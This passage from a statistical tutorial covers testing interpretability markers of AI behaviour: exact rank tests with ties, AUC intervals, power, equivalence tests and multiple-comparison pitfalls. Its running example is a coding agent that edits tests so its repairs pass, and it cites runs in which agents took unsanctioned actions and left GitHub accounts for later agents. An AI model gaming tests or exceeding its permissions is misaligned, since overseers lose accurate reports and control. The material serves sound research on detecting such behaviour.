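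Suppose that in the ten repair jobs the feature was active in two of the four runs with the behaviour and in none of the six without it. Each active run has a higher value than all six runs without the behaviour, which gives 12 higher pairs. The other two runs with the behaviour tie with all six, and each of these 12 ties counts as half, so U = 12 + 6 = 18 and the AUC is 18 / 24 = 0.75. The eight inactive runs all have the value zero, so the exact p-value depends only on which two of the ten runs are active. There are 45 possible pairs. Six have both active runs in the behaviour group, and none of the other 39 gives an AUC as far from 0.5, so the p-value is 6 / 45 ≈ 0.13.

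The feature was inactive in every run without the behaviour, so no other labelling of these values could have given a lower p-value. For groups of four and six, the smallest attainable p-value is 0.0095 without ties but 0.13 when eight of the ten values are zero, so the study could not have reached significance with these values. If the feature had been active in three of the four runs with the behaviour and in no other run, the p-value would have been 4 / 120 = 0.033.

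The normal approximation has a correction for ties, which reduces the variance. Here the corrected approximation gives a p-value of 0.068, about half the exact one. Without the correction, it gives 0.20. Researchers should check which p-value their software reports, because some programs switch to the approximation whenever there are ties, even in very small groups.

*Case for omitting tied observations in the two-sample t-test* argues for dropping tied observations. This would be a poor choice for sparse features, because a zero is a measurement showing that the feature was inactive during that run. In the example above, dropping the zeros would leave only two runs, both with the behaviour, and no runs without it for comparison.

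Ties reduce the number of possible results in an exact test, so its false-positive rate may be well below the intended 5%, and it then misses more real effects. In simulations by Nowak and colleagues with a five-point scale and seven values per group, permutation tests gave false positives only about 2.4% of the time.

### An exact procedure in a study of agent societies

Bin Tareaf (2026) applied these points in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, in which twelve open-weight models each played economic and social games with copies of itself. The study measured behaviours, such as how often agents cooperate, rather than internal markers, but the statistical problem is the same. In the repeated games, each model usually had 30 runs of the standard version and 10 of each altered version, such as one that listed the two actions in the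 opposite order.

Bin Tareaf compared the versions with a Mann-Whitney test, using the exact distribution given the observed ties. Bin Tareaf explains that this keeps reported p-values from falling below the smallest attainable one. The paper gives Cliff's delta as the effect size and applies Holm's correction within each family of tests.

A result for the model Phi-3 shows how ties affect the exact p-value. In one game, 24 agents try to agree on a name, and each run is scored one if they form a shared convention and zero if they don't. Phi-3 formed a convention in 27 of its 30 standard runs (90%), but in none of the ten runs where the agents' persona appeared as a table instead of a sentence. There are about 848 million ways to choose ten runs out of 40, and 286 of them pick only from the 13 runs that failed. The exact p-value is therefore 286 / 848 million, or about 0.0000003. Perfect separation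 without ties would have given a p-value 286 times smaller. Both values are small enough that ties don't change the conclusion, but they could matter in a study a quarter of the size with the same proportions.

Bin Tareaf drops a comparison from the family, rather than entering it with a p-value of 1, if either version has fewer than three runs or if all the values are the same. One-shot games had six standard runs and only two per altered version, and the paper describes these results without testing them. This is reasonable because two runs against six can't give a p-value below 2 / 28 = 0.071.

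The limit of three is partly a matter of judgement. Two runs against thirty could give a p-value of 2 / 496 = 0.004, but the result would depend on two runs of a model in one setting, and a single mislabelled run could undo it. Having three runs also doesn't guarantee that a test can reach significance, as three against three shows. Researchers could adopt a stricter rule and calculate the smallest attainable p-value for every comparison, given the group sizes and ties, before they look at which run has which label.

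### Intervals for the AUC

A p-value of 0.067 doesn't say how well the marker might really separate the outcomes. A 95% confidence interval is a range from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. For the AUC, many researchers use the standard error that Hanley and McNeil proposed in 1982. With A for the observed AUC, it is the square root of

[A(1 − A) + (n1 − 1)(Q1 − A²) + (n2 − 1)(Q2 − A²)] / (n1 × n2)

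Q1 is the probability that two random runs with the behaviour both have higher values than a random run without it, and Q2 is the probability that a random run with the behaviour has a higher value than both of two random runs without it. Hanley and McNeil approximate Q1 as A / (2 − A) and Q2 as 2A² / (1 + A). For the ten runs, Q1 is 0.778, Q2 is 0.817 and the standard error is 0.129. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an interval from 0.62 to 1.13.

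The upper end is impossible, because no AUC exceeds 1. The lower end is a worse problem, because it lies above 0.5 and so suggests a significant result, while the exact test does not reject. The two disagree partly because the test uses a standard deviation of 0.195, which applies when the true AUC is 0.5, and the interval uses 0.129, which applies when the true AUC is 0.875. An AUC near 1 cannot vary much upwards, so its estimated standard error shrinks and its distribution becomes lopsided, which a symmetrical interval does not reflect. With perfect separation, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 1 to 1, which would mean complete certainty from as few as two runs.

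A better method calculates the interval on the logit scale, log(A / (1 − A)), which has no upper or lower limit, and then converts the ends back. It usually takes its standard error from a formula by DeLong and colleagues that works directly from the data. *Transcutaneous Electrical Nerve Stimulation Integrated into Pants*, a trial of pain relief after hip surgery, writes out the whole calculation. For the ten runs it goes as follows:

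1. For each run with the behaviour, find the share of other runs that it beats: 1, 1, 5/6 and 4/6. The variance of these shares, divided by four, is 0.0064.
2. For each run without the behaviour, find the share of behaviour runs that beat it: 1/2, 3/4, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The variance divided by six is 0.0073.
3. Add the two and take the square root, which gives a standard error of 0.117.
4. Divide by A(1 − A) = 0.109 to get the standard error on the logit scale, 1.07.
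5. The logit of 0.875 is 1.95, so the interval on that scale runs from −0.15 to 4.04. Converted back, it runs from 0.46 to 0.98.

This interval stays below 1 and includes 0.5, consistent with the exact test. It is so wide that the ten runs are compatible with both a marker that separates the outcomes almost perfectly and a useless one.

Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve*, compared confidence intervals by simulation. With 40 observations in two equal groups and a true AUC of 0.9, three intervals that don't use the logit transformation contained the true value only 88% to 90% of the time. The logit interval's coverage was 95% to 96% across their main scenarios, but fell slightly below 95% when one group was nine times as large as the other. Their own simpler formula, which needs only the AUC and the total number of observations, did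 well with equal groups, but its coverage fell to between 76% and 78% at nine to one, which makes it unsuitable for studying rare behaviours.

The smallest total in these simulations was 40, so they are limited evidence for ten runs. The logit interval also cannot be calculated when the AUC is 1, because the logit is then infinite. The Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions that Kottas and colleagues also tested, can still be calculated. It treats the AUC as a share of n1 + n2 independent trials. For four against four with perfect separation, it runs from 0.68 to 1. For three against three, it runs from 0.61 to 1 and so excludes 0.5, even though the exact p-value is 0.10. *A New Approach to the Nonparametric Behrens–Fisher Problem With Compatible Confidence Intervals* proposes intervals that stay between 0 and 1 and match the decisions of an accompanying test. In its simulations,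 they were accurate over a wider range of true values than intervals based on the Brunner-Munzel test, a relative of the Mann-Whitney test that allows for unequal spreads. For three or four perfectly separated runs, it is probably most useful to print the list of values with the exact p-value.

### Other tests on the same ten runs

The Mann-Whitney test ignores the distances between values, while the t-test uses them by dividing the difference between the two averages by its standard error. This is an advantage if the marker is roughly normally distributed in both groups, especially when the groups are very small. Suppose three runs with the behaviour have marker values of 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94, and three without it have 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14. The exact rank test gives a p-value of 0.10, the smallest possible with groups of this size, while the t-test gives about one in a million. Most readers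 would side with the t-test here, although its p-value depends on the assumption of normality, which six values can't confirm. A marker that is usually zero and occasionally very large is plainly not normally distributed.

An outlier can raise the t-test's p-value even when it favours the hypothesis. On the original ten runs, the standard t-test gives a p-value of 0.053. If the highest value among the runs with the behaviour were 9.1 instead of 0.91, the averages would be much further apart, but the p-value would rise to 0.20 because the spread would grow even faster. The Mann-Whitney result would not change. Taking logarithms of the activations doesn't change it either, which removes one arbitrary choice from the analysis.

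*t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies* prefers Welch's version of the t-test, which allows unequal spreads. It also notes that a small p-value from the rank test can be hard to interpret, since a difference in spread can produce one even when the means and medians are equal. The t-test directly tests whether the average activation differs. The AUC more closely matches the claim that a higher marker value means the behaviour is more likely.

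The exact Mann-Whitney test is a permutation test that uses U as its statistic. A permutation test can also use the difference in averages. With that statistic, 13 of the 210 arrangements of the ten runs are at least as extreme as the real one, so the p-value is 13 / 210 = 0.062. This version takes account of the distances between values without assuming normality, but one huge activation can dominate the result. Both tests need interchangeable labels.

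The Brunner-Munzel test divides AUC − 0.5 by a standard error estimated from the data, usually the DeLong estimate. *Revisiting the Brunner-Munzel test from the viewpoint of local linear approximation* (2026) repeats a recommendation to use the test's permutation version when the smaller group has fewer than about ten members. In the paper's simulations of small samples, the ordinary version produced too many false positives. Nowak and colleagues favour a variant with a different variance estimate and fewer degrees of freedom. Its false positive rate stayed close to 5% when both groups had at least 15 members and fell somewhat below 5% with smaller groups.

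| Test on the ten runs | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Mann-Whitney, exact | 0.067 |
| Mann-Whitney, normal approximation | 0.055 |
| Mann-Whitney, normal approximation with continuity correction | 0.070 |
| t-test, equal spreads | 0.053 |
| t-test, Welch's version | 0.062 |
| Permutation test on the difference in averages | 0.062 |
| Brunner-Munzel, ordinary | 0.013 |
| Brunner-Munzel, permutation version | 0.048 |
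| Brunner-Munzel, variant favoured by Nowak and colleagues | 0.06 |

The ordinary Brunner-Munzel test stands out because of its standard error of 0.117, which is too small for the same reason the Hanley-McNeil interval is too narrow. The permutation version, which gives p = 0.048, is harder to dismiss because the literature recommends it for groups of this size. A researcher who had chosen it in advance, rather than after running all nine tests, could honestly report a significant result even though the exact Mann-Whitney test gives p = 0.067 on the same data.

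For groups this small, the exact Mann-Whitney test is a sensible default because it needs no estimate of the spread and anyone can check it by counting. If the groups are likely to have unequal spreads, the permutation version of the Brunner-Munzel test is better. Earlier data on the marker's distribution may justify a t-test.

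## What low power does to positive and negative results

The ten repair jobs gave an exact p-value of 0.067. The feature may have nothing to do with editing tests, or it may be a good marker that ten runs were too few to confirm. The lower the study's power, the more plausible the second explanation is. Low power also makes significant results less trustworthy.

### How many runs a rank test needs

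The statistician Gottfried Noether derived a short formula for the number of runs that a Mann-Whitney test needs:

N = (z_α + z_power)² / (12 × c × (1 − c) × (AUC − 0.5)²)

N is the total number of runs, and c is the share that show the behaviour. The AUC is the true value the researcher wants to detect, not a sample estimate. The two z-values come from the normal curve: z_α is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z_power is 0.84 for 80% power, so the numerator is (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 7.85. *A Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney Test for Latent Variables* gives the formula for a one-sided test, for which z_α is 1.64.

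Suppose the true AUC is 0.70. If half the runs show the behaviour, the denominator is 12 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.12, so N is 7.85 / 0.12, which rounds up to 66 runs. If only one run in ten shows it, the denominator falls to 0.0432 and N rises to 182.

| True AUC | Half the runs show the behaviour | One in ten | One in a hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 262 | 727 | 6,607 |
| 0.70 | 66 | 182 | 1,652 |
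| 0.80 | 30 | 81 | 735 |
| 0.90 | 17 | 46 | 413 |

Halving the AUC's distance from 0.5 quadruples the number of runs needed. When the behaviour is rare, a study needs more runs in total but fewer that show the behaviour. For an AUC of 0.70, a balanced study needs 33 runs with the behaviour, compared with about 18 if one run in ten shows it and about 17 if one in a hundred does. Adding more runs without the behaviour doesn't reduce that number below about 17. These figures assume independent runs, so a study that repeats a few prompts needs more runs.

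### Where the formula fails

Noether simplified the problem by using the variance that the AUC has when the marker is useless, even though the calculation is about a marker that works. Happ, Bathke and Brunner (2018), in *Optimal sample size planning for the Wilcoxon‐Mann‐Whitney test*, warn that the two variances can differ a lot, which leaves a study with too little power or more than it needs. Without ties, their own formula for the same test is

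N = (1.96 × √(1/12) + 0.84 × √((1 − c) × V1 + c × V0))² / (c × (1 − c) × (AUC − 0.5)²)

V1 and V0 are the variances of the shares that DeLong's method uses, V1 for the runs with the behaviour and V0 for the runs without it. Setting both to 1/12 gives Noether's formula again.

Two invented markers both have a true AUC of 0.75, and one run in ten shows the behaviour. With the first marker, each behaviour run's value is distributed like the highest value from three random ordinary runs. With the second, half the behaviour runs have higher values than every ordinary run and the other half look like ordinary runs, perhaps because the behaviour has two causes and the marker picks up only one. Noether's formula gives 117 runs for both markers, while the fuller formula gives 97 for the first and 122 for the second.

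The fuller formula needs the two distributions, which a researcher rarely knows in advance. Happ and colleagues suggest taking earlier data for one group and simulating the other by changing those data by the smallest effect that would matter. For example, they halve the seizure counts of 28 epilepsy patients on a placebo to represent patients on a useful drug. A marker researcher could do something similar with pilot runs. The method also handles ties, so it suits features that are usually zero.

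Both formulas rely on the normal approximation, which is poor in very small groups. For four runs against six, Noether's formula gives 80% power only at a true AUC of 1.02, above the maximum possible value of 1. An exact calculation for markers of the first kind (with the "highest of three" replaced by the highest of a larger number) puts the required AUC at 0.95. Noether's formula also requires at least 11 runs in any balanced study, although eight runs, four against four, are enough if the marker always separates the groups.

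### Ten cases in 122 runs

In AISI's cyber-security challenge, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. If someone had recorded a marker in all of them, the comparison would be 10 runs against 112. Solving Noether's formula for the AUC gives

AUC = 0.5 + 2.80 / √(12 × 10 × 112 / 122) = 0.77

A marker would therefore need a true AUC of about 0.77 for an 80% chance of a significant result. Donnelly and colleagues tried 22 ways of reading the Jacobian lens at 11 positions, and even the best combination had a median AUC of 0.717 over four sets of prompts. A marker with that AUC would reach significance in AISI's data about 62% of the time. AISI would need 218 runs, 96 more than it had, to detect an AUC of 0.70 with 80% power at the same rate of misbehaviour.

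The required AUC of 0.77 is optimistic because it pools different models. For the 43 runs with Mythos 5 alone, nine of which showed the behaviour, it is 0.80. The runs also weren't independent. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in the ten runs and traced most to a single sustained line of activity by one agent. One agent also left accounts and files on GitHub that later agents found and used. If only five of the nine Mythos 5 cases counted as separate, the required AUC would be about 0.89.

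### What a null result leaves open

Suppose the feature in the ten repair jobs is a marker of the first kind, with a true AUC of 0.75. By exact calculation, comparing four runs with six would give a significant result only 19% of the time. A researcher who got a non-significant result would therefore be wrong to conclude that the feature is unrelated to editing tests.

In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) takes a failed test to support only the verdict "not established". The study tests whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused the answer, which was a planted sentence reporting that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Eftekharizadeh counted the questions on which each model resisted the suggestion, since this was always the smaller group, and simulated the power at that count. Qwen3-1.7B had 201 such questions and needed 154. Qwen3-8B had 389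 and needed 429, so its power was 0.86 instead of the planned 0.90. The paper reports this shortfall, and no questions could be added because the study had already used all 2,116 eligible ones.

A researcher can say more than "not established" by reporting an interval. On one set of prompts, Donnelly and colleagues' best probe at its best position had an AUC of 0.527, with a 95% interval from 0.465 to 0.590, so any real effect there is probably small. The interval for the ten repair jobs, 0.46 to 0.98, is too wide to support that conclusion.

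An equivalence test turns this into a formal decision. The researcher chooses a margin, say 0.10, and tests the null hypothesis that the true AUC is at least that far from 0.5. Two one-sided tests, one for each direction, must both reject it, which amounts to checking that the 90% interval lies entirely between 0.40 and 0.60. For a useless marker to have an 80% chance of passing, a balanced study needs about 286 runs, more than four times as many as it needs to detect an AUC of 0.70. With fewer than about 90 runs, even an observed AUC of exactly 0.5 would fail.

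The margin has to be set independently of the result. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compares two kinds of probe across ten models and sets the margin at 0.03 on its correlation scale, twice a tolerance already measured for differences between layers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) instead calculates the smallest margin that each result would pass. It calls these numbers exclusion bounds, because a margin calculated from the data can only show which effects are too large to be plausible. When a bound is very wide, as in one replication with a Mistral model, it calls the result inconclusive.

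*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of a sycophancy benchmark, interprets two non-significant results differently. In free-form answers from Qwen3-4B, the position effect was 0.7 percentage points, and the test placed it within the planned margin of 4.5 points, so the paper calls it a confirmed null. Multiple-choice answers from a compressed version of the same model covered fewer items. The estimate there was −7.8 points and the bound was 15.2 points, so the paper calls the result unresolved.

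In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, which reports the most precise null result, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of eight models and asked them whether anything had changed. Over 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered trials, the answers had an AUC of 0.5007, and an equivalence test put any advantage over chance below 0.15 percentage points. To check that the set-up could detect a real effect, Ferrara also trained a model to report such changes, and it correctly identified all 100 altered trials and all 100 unaltered ones. Few marker studies include a check like this, and more should.

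Ferrara's bound is narrower than 11,216 pairs of continuous scores would normally allow, probably because the answers hardly vary. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same answer in every scorable trial, so all its pairs tied and its AUC was exactly 0.5. Yet its stated confidence separated the two kinds of trial with an AUC of 0.647. The null result is convincing for yes-or-no answers but doesn't extend to everything the model writes.

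### Significant estimates are too high

With four runs against six, an observed AUC must be at least 22/24, or 0.917, to be significant. If the true AUC is 0.75, every significant study therefore overestimates it. For markers of the first kind, the significant estimates average 0.96. Publishing only the significant results is enough to inflate the published estimates, even if no one acts dishonestly.

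The exaggeration shrinks as studies grow. With 21 runs in each group, an observed AUC of about 0.68 is enough to reach significance, so most estimates do, including many below the true value. The significant estimates average about 0.77.

Inflated estimates also lead researchers to make the next study too small. A researcher who puts the estimated AUC of 0.96 into Noether's formula gets 13 runs for a balanced re-run. If the true AUC is 0.75, the same formula gives 13 runs only about 34% power, so the re-run will probably fail. The researcher may then wrongly conclude that the marker was never real. It is safer to plan for the smallest AUC that would make the marker useful, or for a value near the lower end of the first study's interval.

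### How many significant markers are real

With a 5% false-positive rate, far fewer than 95% of significant results may be true, and low power reduces that share further. Suppose researchers test 1,000 markers, each in a separate study, and 100 of the markers really predict the behaviour. At 80% power, the tests detect 80 of the real markers and also flag 5% of the 900 useless ones, which is 45. So 80 of the 125 significant markers, or 64%, are real. At 30% power, the tests detect only 30 real markers but still flag 45 useless ones, so the share falls to 40%.

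| Share of tested markers that are real | Real among significant, 80% power | Real among significant, 30% power |
|---|---|---|
| One in two | 94% | 86% |
| One in ten | 64% | 40% |
| One in a hundred | 14% | 6% |

Nobody knows which row applies to interpretability. A marker backed by a good theory may belong in the first row. A marker that a researcher picked from a dictionary of millions of features because its label sounded right may belong in the last row, or below it. Common practice in the field doesn't help settle the question. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, notes that many interpretability findings rest on small sets of examples or on qualitative judgement.

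A stricter threshold raises the share of significant results that are real. In a study with 80% power at the 5% level, about half of the real markers reach p = 0.005, compared with one in 200 useless markers. If one marker in ten is real, about 92% of the results below 0.005 are real. The ten repair jobs could never reach this threshold, because their smallest possible p-value is 0.0095.

Replication attempts in psychology show the same pattern. Bogdan reports that studies replicated 74% of the time when their main p-values were 0.005 or lower, but only 28% of the time when they were between 0.005 and 0.05. Papers in which more than a third of the significant p-values were above 0.01 replicated 33% of the time, compared with 62% for the rest. Bogdan calculates that only about 26% of significant p-values should fall between 0.01 and 0.05 in an honest study with 80% power. A paper whose significant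 results nearly all fall in that range is therefore suspicious.

These percentages don't transfer directly to marker studies, because psychologists study people and their replication rates reflect selective reporting as well as low power. But the same arithmetic applies in both fields, so a single marker with p = 0.03 from a dozen runs deserves little confidence.

### When more runs are cheap

Bogdan advises interpretability researchers who get a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 to collect more data, since data are usually easy to collect, and to aim for p below 0.001. This is good advice for the coding agent. If four runs in ten show the behaviour and the true AUC is 0.75, Noether's formula gives 44 runs for 80% power at the 5% level, and another 34 repair jobs might take an afternoon. The researcher should fix the number of runs in advance, because adding runs until the result is significant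 produces extra false positives. A researcher who wants to check the data along the way can use a group sequential design, which schedules the checks in advance and adjusts the significance threshold for them. *Group sequential methods for the Mann-Whitney parameter* extends the approach of Happ and colleagues to studies that add data in stages.

The advice is harder to follow for rare or harmful behaviours like those in AISI's runs. In other studies, it is easy to add prompts but hard to add models. Donnelly and colleagues ran many thousands of prompts through a single specially trained model, and they say that building each model is costly. They would learn more about that model by running more prompts, but very little about others. In these situations, a researcher may have to test one marker instead of many, report the interval, and accept that the question stays open.

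More runs also make a biased estimate more precise without removing the bias. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), the researchers asked three language models to explain an agent's wrong actions, 20 cases for each model, and counted how often the explanations justified the mistake. They say 20 cases are too few to rank the models, and recommend at least 100. By a rough calculation, 20 cases per model give 80% power to tell a rate of 80% from one of 40%, and 100 cases give the same power to tell 80% from about 62%. But the researchers' logs don't show exactly how they selected the 20 cases, so they can't rule out cherry-picking, and a larger sample chosen the same way would have the same problem.

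### A minimum number of rows

Some researchers leave out small comparisons so that they don't mislead readers. In their detailed tables, Donnelly and colleagues print a dash instead of an AUC whenever either class (answers with the section sign or answers without it) has 30 or fewer rows. Their classes became smaller and less balanced further into the answer, because they kept a position only if the model hadn't yet printed the sign, to avoid reading the sign itself. On the reasoning puzzles, the tables give an AUC for their best probe under all four system prompts at four tokens into the answer, but under only one at 16 tokens. They call the scores from inside the answer tentative even where the classes are large enough to report.

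A limit of 30 is reasonable and much stricter than Bin Tareaf's minimum of three runs. With 31 rows in each class, a test has 80% power to detect a true AUC of about 0.71. With 31 rows in one class and a thousand in the other, it has the same power to detect an AUC of about 0.65. But many of the AUCs in the tables lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and with 31 rows in each class, the 95% interval around an AUC of 0.5 runs from about 0.36 to 0.64. A comparison that barely passes the limit therefore cannot distinguish a weak marker from a useless one.

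The rule would exclude most of the small studies described so far. AISI's ten cases fall well short of it, and so do the roughly four section signs that Donnelly's model printed in 1,800 agent scenarios. With counts this small, the individual marker values are more informative than an AUC reported to three decimal places.

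## How many uncorrected tests produce false markers

So far, the researcher with ten repair jobs has tested a single feature. If "tampering with tests" gave a p-value of 0.067, most people would go on to test others. The dictionary probably also has features for deleting code, taking shortcuts and apologising, and each takes only seconds to test. Every extra test adds another chance of a false positive.

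### The chance of at least one false positive

Suppose the researcher tests m markers and none of them has anything to do with the behaviour. At a significance threshold of α, each test avoids a false positive with probability 1 − α. If the tests are independent, these probabilities multiply, so all m tests avoid one with probability (1 − α)^m. The chance of at least one false positive, known as the family-wise error rate, is therefore

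1 − (1 − α)^m

For twelve tests at the 5% level, this is 1 − 0.95^12 = 0.46.

The same reasoning applies to AUC. With four runs against six, one useless marker in fifteen reaches an AUC of 0.875 in either direction. The chance that at least one of twelve useless markers does so is 1 − (14/15)^12 = 0.56. If the feature in the repair jobs was the best of twelve, its AUC is about what luck would produce.

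| Useless markers tested | At least one false positive at the 5% level | At least one AUC of 0.875 in either direction, 4 runs against 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 7% |
| 5 | 23% | 29% |
| 12 | 46% | 56% |
| 20 | 64% | 75% |
| 100 | 99% | over 99% |

On these ten runs, the exact Mann-Whitney test gives slightly fewer false positives than the middle column shows, because it flags a useless marker as predictive only 8 times in 210 (3.8%). Twelve such tests still have a 37% chance of producing at least one false positive.

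The expected number of false positives is more informative for a whole dictionary. A dictionary of 24,576 features, which is small next to those of Templeton and colleagues, yields about 24,576 × 0.05 ≈ 1,229 false positives at the 5% level if no feature predicts the behaviour. About 234 features would separate the two groups of the ten repair jobs perfectly by chance, since 2 of the 210 possible arrangements do so. A researcher will probably find one among them whose label fits the behaviour. The real number would be lower because many features are zero in all ten runs and can't separate the groups.

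### When the markers are correlated

Features in one dictionary often overlap. For example, "unit tests" and "test files" would tend to be active in the same runs. If two markers always rank the runs in the same order, testing both is the same as testing one. Such correlation lowers the chance of at least one false positive. If the test statistics of twelve useless markers have pairwise correlations of 0.5, the chance falls from 46% to about 32%. At a correlation of 0.9 it is about 13%, and with twelve identical markers it is 5%. Other kinds of dependence can raise it above 46%, but never above 12 × 0.05 = 60%.

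Correlation between features makes the number of false positives vary more from study to study, but the expected number stays at 1,229 for the dictionary. Nearly every study would find between 1,160 and 1,300 if the features were independent, whereas with strongly correlated features many would find far fewer and some would find several thousand.

A large group of false positives can look convincing. Suppose the four jobs in which the agent edited the test all happened to involve databases. Every feature related to databases would then separate the groups, and a researcher might mistake thirty such features for thirty independent confirmations.

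### Choices that multiply tests

A researcher who sticks to one marker still has to decide how to measure it and what to compare it with:

- which layer to read
- which token position to use, such as the end of the prompt or the first edit
- whether to average over tokens or take the maximum
- what threshold makes a feature count as active
- which outputs count as the behaviour
- whether high or low values should predict it
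- which runs to exclude, for example because the agent crashed

Seven choices with two options each give 2^7 = 128 ways to analyse one marker. Many will give similar results, so they amount to fewer than 128 independent tests, but still many more than one. Donnelly and colleagues read the Jacobian lens using 242 combinations of method and position, and readers can allow for this because the paper gives the number of methods and positions.

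In the ten repair jobs, several small changes turn p = 0.067 into a significant result. All of the p-values below are exact.

| Change to the analysis | Groups | AUC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 against 6 | 0.875 | 0.067 |
| Test only the observed direction | 4 against 6 | 0.875 | 0.033 |
| Exclude the run at 0.70 | 4 against 5 | 0.95 | 0.032 |
| Exclude the run at 0.42 | 3 against 6 | 0.94 | 0.048 |
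| Count the run at 0.70 as "edits the test" | 5 against 5 | 0.96 | 0.016 |

Every change could have an honest reason. For example, the agent in the run at 0.70 may have left the test's code alone but changed a settings file that the test reads, and a careful person could label that run either way.

### Why one reported p-value can hide a search

The meaning of a p-value depends on the whole procedure, including how the researcher chose the analysis. A researcher who tries 24 combinations of layer, position and averaging rule and publishes only the best one has had 24 chances to get a low p-value, even though the paper reports just one.

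The problem can arise even if a researcher runs only one test. Suppose they plot the ten values, notice that the run at 0.70 doesn't fit the pattern, find that its repair job was unusually long, and exclude it. They then run one test, in good faith, and get p = 0.032. But if a different run hadn't fit the pattern, they would probably have found something unusual about that one and excluded it instead.

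With ten runs, 8 of the 210 possible arrangements give a significant result, a false-positive rate of 3.8%. If the researcher may exclude any one run, or none, 34 arrangements can give a significant result and the rate rises to 16%. With twelve independent markers and a free choice of exclusion for each, the chance of at least one false positive is 88%. Readers cannot tell from the published p-value whether the researcher excluded a run before or after seeing the plot.

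### Scoring the best marker on the runs that selected it

Picking the best marker also inflates its AUC. With four runs in one group and six in the other, the best of twelve independent useless markers has an average AUC of 0.87, if prediction in either direction counts. With twenty runs in each group, the average is still about 0.68. A real marker's AUC is inflated too, because a marker is more likely to come first when chance has raised its AUC.

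Cross-validation doesn't always prevent false markers. If a researcher picks the ten features with the highest AUC over all the runs and then cross-validates a classifier that uses them, the held-out runs in each round have already helped to pick the features. To avoid this, the researcher has to repeat the selection inside each round, using only the training runs. Ten runs are too few for that, and only fresh runs would help.

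### A dead salmon and a random network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotional situations, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem and a deeper one. Its minimal example uses BERT, an older language model, with random weights. The researchers gave this untrained network 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged the activations over each sentence, and summarised every layer by its principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. They tested whether each component in each layer correlated with the sentiment of the review. Some did at p < 0.05,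 and a simple probe also did better than guessing.

According to the paper, the individual correlations should disappear after a correction for multiple tests, as they would for the salmon. The probe is the harder case, because a random network still passes on some information about the words in a sentence, and a probe can learn to use it. No correction will remove a result based on real information, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that the model had computed the sentiment.

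As a remedy, the paper proposes a randomised-model null. The researcher applies the whole method to B copies of the network with random weights and calculates

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the real model) / (B + 1)

Like an exact rank test, this has a smallest attainable p-value, which is 1 / (B + 1), or about 0.048 for 20 copies and 0.0099 for 100. The paper tries the method in three experiments, each with 100 randomised copies and ten-fold cross-validation:

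- **Sentiment.** Probes on trained BERT predicted the sentiment of 1,000 sentences far better than guessing at every layer. No layer was significantly better than the randomised copies, though the later layers came closer.
- **Parts of speech.** On 500 sentences, only the middle layers were significantly better than the randomised copies. Much of the information is already present in the representations of single words, before the network combines them.
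- **Places.** Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, another small model. Here the copies kept the trained word representations, and only the later processing was random. The word representations alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random processing reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, whereas the trained model's layers improved it slightly and ended clearly above the random copies.

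On these sentences, the sentiment probe can't separate what BERT learned from what any network with the same architecture would pass on. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment.

Marker studies would need to adapt the method, because a network with random weights writes gibberish and never refuses a request or edits a test. The researcher can feed the trained model's transcripts to the random copies and keep the original labels. If a probe on the copies predicts refusals as well as one on the trained model, it is probably relying on the text of the request. As with shuffled labels, the researcher has to repeat any selection, such as choosing the best layer, in every copy.

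*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also argues that correcting for multiple tests and random models is a low standard. The deeper problem, according to the paper, is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well, so two careful researchers can reach different answers even if chance misled neither of them.

### 7,561 analyses of one behaviour

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how often this happens. The study examines circuits, small parts of a network's wiring that supposedly explain a behaviour. The EU's AI Act requires companies to document how high-risk systems work, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would file the same explanation.

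The model was GPT-2 small and the task was to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. Mahale varied seven choices:

- the objective for finding the circuit
- the method of switching off the rest of the network
- the altered prompts for comparison
- the measure of success
- the threshold for the circuit's size
- the wording of the prompts
- the random seed, which determined the sample of prompts

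Every option came from published software, and Mahale registered the plan, which covered 18,480 combinations, before the main run. One of the seven objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations, and 8,279 of those found no circuit that met the threshold rule. The remaining 7,561 each produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and whether it lies in the early, middle or late layers of the network.

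Two randomly chosen analyses produced different statements 73.2% of the time. With nine possible statements, the maximum possible rate was 88.9%. The most common statement, in 41% of analyses, was that a large circuit in the early layers explains the behaviour. The second most common, in 28%, was that a small circuit in the late layers explains it.

| Analyses compared | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
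| All 7,561 | 73.2% |
| Same random seed | 73.1% |
| Same method of switching off the rest | 70.1% |
| Same measure of success | 59.4% |
| Same circuit size, statement about layers only | 27.1% |

The random seed has little effect, so sampling more prompts in the same way would probably not make the analysts agree. Circuit size has a large effect, and Mahale warns that it distorts several of the overall figures. The 27.1% is therefore a fairer summary than the headline number. Random circuits of matching sizes disagreed about the layers 38.2% of the time, so the real circuits contain some information. Discarding analyses also left the set unbalanced, with one of the four measures of success supplying 52% of the circuits instead of the planned 25%.

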